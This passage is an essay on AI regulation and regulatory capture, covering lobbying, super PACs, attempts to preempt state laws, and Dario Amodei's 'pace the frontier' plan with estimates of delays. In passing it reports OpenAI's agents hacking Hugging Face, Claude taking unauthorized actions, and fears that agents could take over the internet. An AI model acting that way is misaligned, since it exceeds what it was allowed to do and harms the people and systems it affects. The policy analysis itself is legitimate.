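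The growth is mostly at companies whose main business is AI. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million a year later, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in that quarter than a year before. (POGO's totals for these three companies are higher than those in the table, so its growth rate is more useful here than its dollar amounts.)

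Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for these five companies and Microsoft in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

This money can't all be counted as pressure against regulation. Meta also lobbies on taxes, privacy and content moderation, and the filings don't divide its spending by subject. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, and it has often wanted stricter rules than its rivals have. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants more oversight of AI, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

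Steinhauser also thought the companies were spending so much because the public was demanding regulation. If he's right, high spending may be a sign that an industry is losing. A company facing ten hostile bills will hire more lobbyists than one facing none, so a simple comparison of lobbying and bills could make it look as if the lobbying caused the bills.

### Staff who move between government and AI companies

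Lobbying totals don't include the influence companies may gain through the revolving door. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums in 2023. Birhane and colleagues found 10 revolving-door cases in the articles they studied, six of them in the United States. In four of the 10, an official held a stake in a regulated company while in office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI adviser and publicly attacked Anthropic's lobbying.

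The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024. Several expected the problem to grow once the government had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were also few credible experts outside the industry.

A change of job isn't evidence that someone changed their views to get it. Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025 and later joined OpenAI, but he had argued against a regulator for AI models before he held either job. Influence is harder to judge when officials want an industry job but never leave government. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the hope of a future job can be enough to make an agency withhold information.

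Companies also help pay for some technical staff in Congress. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could be due to the industry's influence, or to technical staff being able to tell when a rule won't work.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

Efforts to preempt state AI laws are a better test of the companies' power than their spending, because the results are public. Several large technology companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that nobody could reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic and many state officials of both parties opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove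 it. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal for a national law that would override conflicting state laws.

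A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation. California's SB 53 took effect despite the order and was still binding developers in the autumn of 2026, so the companies hadn't obtained the national override they wanted. Colorado narrowed its law on automated decisions after the order criticized it. The order may have added to the pressure, but the state had already postponed the law once.

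Trump's order is reasonable evidence of capture that weakens regulation. The companies asked for preemption of state rules, and after Congress refused, an administration with close ties to technology investors gave them part of it. But Trump also wanted to beat China in AI, and he might have signed the order without any lobbying. The companies also had a fair argument, since learning the rules of many states is a fixed compliance cost that falls hardest on small firms.

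The industry's push for preemption fits the worry about regulatory capture much better than the worry that visible rules will burden everyday uses without slowing frontier development. A ban on state AI laws would have removed many restrictions on everyday uses, such as Illinois's ban on therapy chatbots, along with rules on the models themselves. The industry was using its influence to protect everyday uses as well as frontier development.

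### What the super PACs bought

AI companies put far more money into the 2026 elections than into lobbying. Tech Oversight estimates that they contributed more than $190 million to super PACs for the midterms, almost ten times what the nine companies on its list spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Separately, Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

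AI companies were split over regulation. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, opposed candidates who wanted strict rules.

In a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, groups tied to Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort to support Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

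The result is weak evidence that money from the companies that opposed regulation decided the race, although it looks like a victory for them. Bores also had millions of dollars of AI money on his side, and Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman whose seat they both wanted. The attacks could still have an effect elsewhere if they make other legislators afraid to sponsor a similar bill, but the Manhattan vote would not show that.

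The November general election went worse for the industry. Its campaign groups did poorly and those that favored safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article also said that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

This result needs the same caution as the primary. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Transformer didn't think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A super PAC that backed more Republicans would have lost more races whatever it said about AI. Win rates can also overstate a group's influence, since a group that supports 20 candidates in safe seats can claim 20 victories without changing any result. To measure the money's effect, researchers would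 have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates who didn't.

The election is evidence against the strongest capture claim, that the industry can buy whatever policy it likes. Stigler expected small groups with a lot at stake to beat a large public that isn't paying attention, but by 2026 many people were paying attention to AI, and the companies were spending against one another.

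### Slowing AI as a popular measure

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. If most voters want AI to slow down, a politician who wants to look active might win more credit by restraining developers than by restricting everyday uses.

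The poll is also some evidence against Koonin's argument that ordinary users will make lasting limits on AI politically unsustainable. But the respondents didn't have to give anything up, and some might change their minds if a limit made the tools they use worse or more expensive.

People may also mean different things by "too fast." One may worry about losing control of advanced systems, and another about being laid off or about a child using chatbots for homework. A ban on chatbots in schools might satisfy someone worried about homework as much as a limit on training would. The poll therefore shows political support for doing something about the speed of AI, but not that this support will go to rules on AI models.

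A popular limit on frontier development could turn out to be symbolic, because voters can see that a legislature has passed a pause but not what is happening inside data centers. For example, a moratorium on training runs above 10^27 operations would sound severe, but Our World in Data estimates that even OpenAI's largest model used slightly less than that.

In a March 2026 Pew survey, about a third of Americans said that data centers do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life (Fortune, 2026). A council that refuses to let a company build a data center limits an input to frontier development, even if residents are mainly worried about their electricity bills, and anyone can check whether the building went up. But the company may build it in another county, and data centers also run the chatbots that people use every day. If enough places refused, developers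 would have to choose between training new models and serving their customers, and users could face higher prices or slower service before frontier development slowed.

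## AI companies that ask to be regulated

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who also testified, wanted rules on particular uses of AI instead of a new agency.

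Stigler expected an industry to ask for licences because they keep newcomers out. Altman told the senators that he didn't want to hold back small companies, open-source developers or researchers, but a licensing system could have helped OpenAI, which had the staff and money to apply. Congress never created the agency, so the proposal can't count as capture. Altman later moved away from the proposal, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful models.

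In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. The evidence from California doesn't support this charge of protective capture well. SB 53, which Anthropic backed, applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in reply. In 2024 Anthropic also secured changes to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that weakened it.

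Still, Sacks had reason to be suspicious. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are open to regulatory capture, and both Stigler's theory and Laffont and Tirole's model support his argument. Safety rules for advanced AI are also hard to evaluate. If a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can check whether it has reduced accidents, so a useless or self-serving rule could last for years.

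Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge are more concerned that rules won't be written at all. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), they argue that companies' own safety practices, such as testing models and training them to behave well, can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Instead of opposing a law, a company could show officials its testing program and let them conclude that the law would add little.

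### What Amodei wants the law to require

Anthropic's requests became much more ambitious in 2026. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a June report in which the company asked the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

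The companies slowed down separately. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too, after its model Claude took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

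*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more skilled group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought a call for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

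In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
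- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one.
- The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The last part is the vaguest. Amodei seems to prefer blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, rather than capping the computing power that companies use for research. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

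### Who agreed and who objected

Amodei published the September essay on a Saturday. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly backed it by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown, which might reduce sales of his company's chips.

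The three rivals' quick agreement is hard to interpret. There is an innocent explanation. In their statement, the employees say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so each may sincerely want a law that would also bind its competitors. But companies can also save a lot of money by agreeing to compete less, which is why antitrust law restricts such agreements and why Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. The Civil Aeronautics Board once protected airlines from price competition, and passengers paid higher fares as a result.

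Axios reported in December that Sacks also called the November plan regulatory capture. From the left, Karpf (2026) had already argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that every part of the September plan benefited Anthropic. He thinks Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, and he would rather the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing rules more aggressively. The complaint about self-regulation doesn't fit the November plan, in which Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

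In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. She described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic, though other developers had welcomed the September version.

Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a more accurate figure for Amodei's offer.

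### Compliance costs for a giant and a start-up

Suppose the law requires a company to employ 20 people on risk assessments at $400,000 each, pay for ten embedded evaluators at the same salary, and spend $8 million on outside tests. The total is $20 million a year, which is 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run but the entire budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year.

A small start-up can't train a frontier model, so a law that covers only very large training runs would cost it nothing. This helps explain why Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, denies that reporting duties for such runs are regulatory capture. If a report cost $500,000 to prepare, it would add 0.05% to the cost of a billion-dollar run.

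Hammond's argument is weaker for the rest of the plan and for mid-sized companies. A challenger might raise $300 million and find a way to reach the frontier with a $100 million training run. Compliance would add 20% to the cost of that run, and the challenger would have no income from older products if the government delayed its first one. An exemption for companies with little revenue would solve that problem, and California's SB 53 has a similar one. But the challenger's model could be as dangerous as anyone else's, so the exemption would protect competition by leaving a gap in the safety rules.

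Amodei's plan would therefore look most like protective capture if it set a low threshold and a slow approval process. Congress hasn't written the bill, and nobody has shown that Anthropic wants those terms.

### What the plan would cost Anthropic

Two parts of the plan would cost Anthropic very little. California law already requires it to publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and it began working with embedded evaluators after the September essay. Making both compulsory would mostly raise its rivals' costs. Karpf is right that Anthropic tends to recommend what it already does, though a company that believed in its own precautions would also recommend them.

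The government's power to block training could be extremely expensive for Anthropic, but the company already faced a similar risk. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about 20 days. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. A law of that kind would give the government more power over training but make its power over releases more predictable. Anthropic might prefer that to the present situation even if it cared only about profit.

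The waiting period is harder to judge. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race, and a mandatory wait could help the leader stay ahead. If a rival is three months behind and everyone has to wait 75 days between models, the rival can't catch up by taking more risks. But Amodei's wording may work against Anthropic, because the wait applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that pushes past the frontier would have to wait, while a company whose new model only matched it might not.

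Anthropic's position on state laws and lawsuits is better evidence against capture. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't think obeying it should protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted to control the rules would normally ask for one weak national law that overrode the states and protected anyone who obeyed it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points for frontier models, but would let national law override the states on everyday matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

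Anthropic has also accepted some costs without a law. It moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In the summer it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features, Axios reported. (That second change burdened customers more than it slowed the frontier.)

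These costs are limited. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted one of only 14 days at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the need to balance safety against pressure from investors. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its place to a less careful rival, which is the reason to want a law. But Anthropic's voluntary measures are therefore poor evidence of how much it would give up under a strict law.

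### Who would pay the evaluators?

Anthropic's employees would write its risk assessments, so the plan depends heavily on the outsiders who check those assessments. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators sit beside those employees, do similar work and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them competitive salaries instead, they would depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

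Amodei compares it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, placed examiners inside Goldman Sachs. One of them, Carmen Segarra, secretly recorded meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. Journalists who published parts of the recordings in 2014 thought they showed examiners who were reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account. Government employment doesn't guarantee independence, although Segarra's conduct suggests that an examiner inside a company can notice a great deal.

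METR, the research group that Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has already assessed Anthropic. In November it published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A company that wanted to reassure the public might not have wanted that published. But SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't really independent and has only authority that Anthropic could take back. When METR helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack, it had to accept OpenAI's limits on what it could study.

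The November plan would fix part of this, because government agencies would license the outside testers and the law would require companies to admit evaluators. Congress could also solve the pay problem by charging the companies a fee and having an agency pay the salaries. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million, or 0.4% of a billion-dollar training run. The evaluators would then not be on the payroll of the company they were checking, as the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA were. An evaluator might still hope for a job at Anthropic later, so Congress might also need a waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had examined.

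### How a six-week delay could cost only days

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is about half its lead.

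The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses a computer model of AI progress to compare policies. The group's median estimate is that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

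The main reason is that Anthropic's research and development didn't stop. Its staff can keep testing ideas on existing models, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have. Anthropic mostly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

The loss can be so small because it depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers already have. If the new model would make research 5% faster than the old one does, getting it 42 days late loses 5% of 42 days' progress, or about 2 days. If it would make research 20% faster, the loss rises to about 8 days. These figures are illustrations, not the project's inputs, and the project's own model is far more complicated.

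The estimate covers only the delayed run. Moving more than 100 people out of frontier teams probably slows research directly, and the delay may have made Anthropic safer. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A short delay could be worthwhile for those reasons even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

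### What would slow research more

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators wouldn't slow development much unless they led someone to stop a training run. The waiting period would slow it automatically, but the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains this and uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

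*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to making models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
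| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
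| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

All these figures come from the same project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. The project also favors much stronger action than Amodei does, including an early pause in AI research. Lifland says the uncertainty is high, and the figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the estimates are roughly right, though, Amodei's waiting period falls well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

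OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit on pretraining loss. Companies would promise not to go beyond a certain level until they could better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan likes the idea of shared measures, but a company could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that didn't use the letter "Z", which would make it look worse at predicting ordinary text than it really was. They think the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

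The waiting period and the cap have an advantage over most of the rules in earlier cases because they restrict research without restricting ordinary users. A company could sell a new model on the day it finished testing, as long as nobody used it to build a better one. That condition would be harder to enforce once rivals could buy access to the model. Users might even gain under the cap. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. elifland and romeo (2026) explain in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that the cap would slow research immediately and the wait would have more effect over the long term, so the best policy might combine them.

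A badly designed rule could burden customers without slowing frontier development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. If the company takes extra computing power for safety from customers, they get worse service and capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes that power from capabilities research, progress slows and safety researchers get more time.

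In Gan's model, shifting computing power from customers to early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. These results depend on how much safety knowledge extra computing power produces, which nobody has measured well. If they hold, a rule could burden everyday users without slowing frontier development and still make that development considerably safer.
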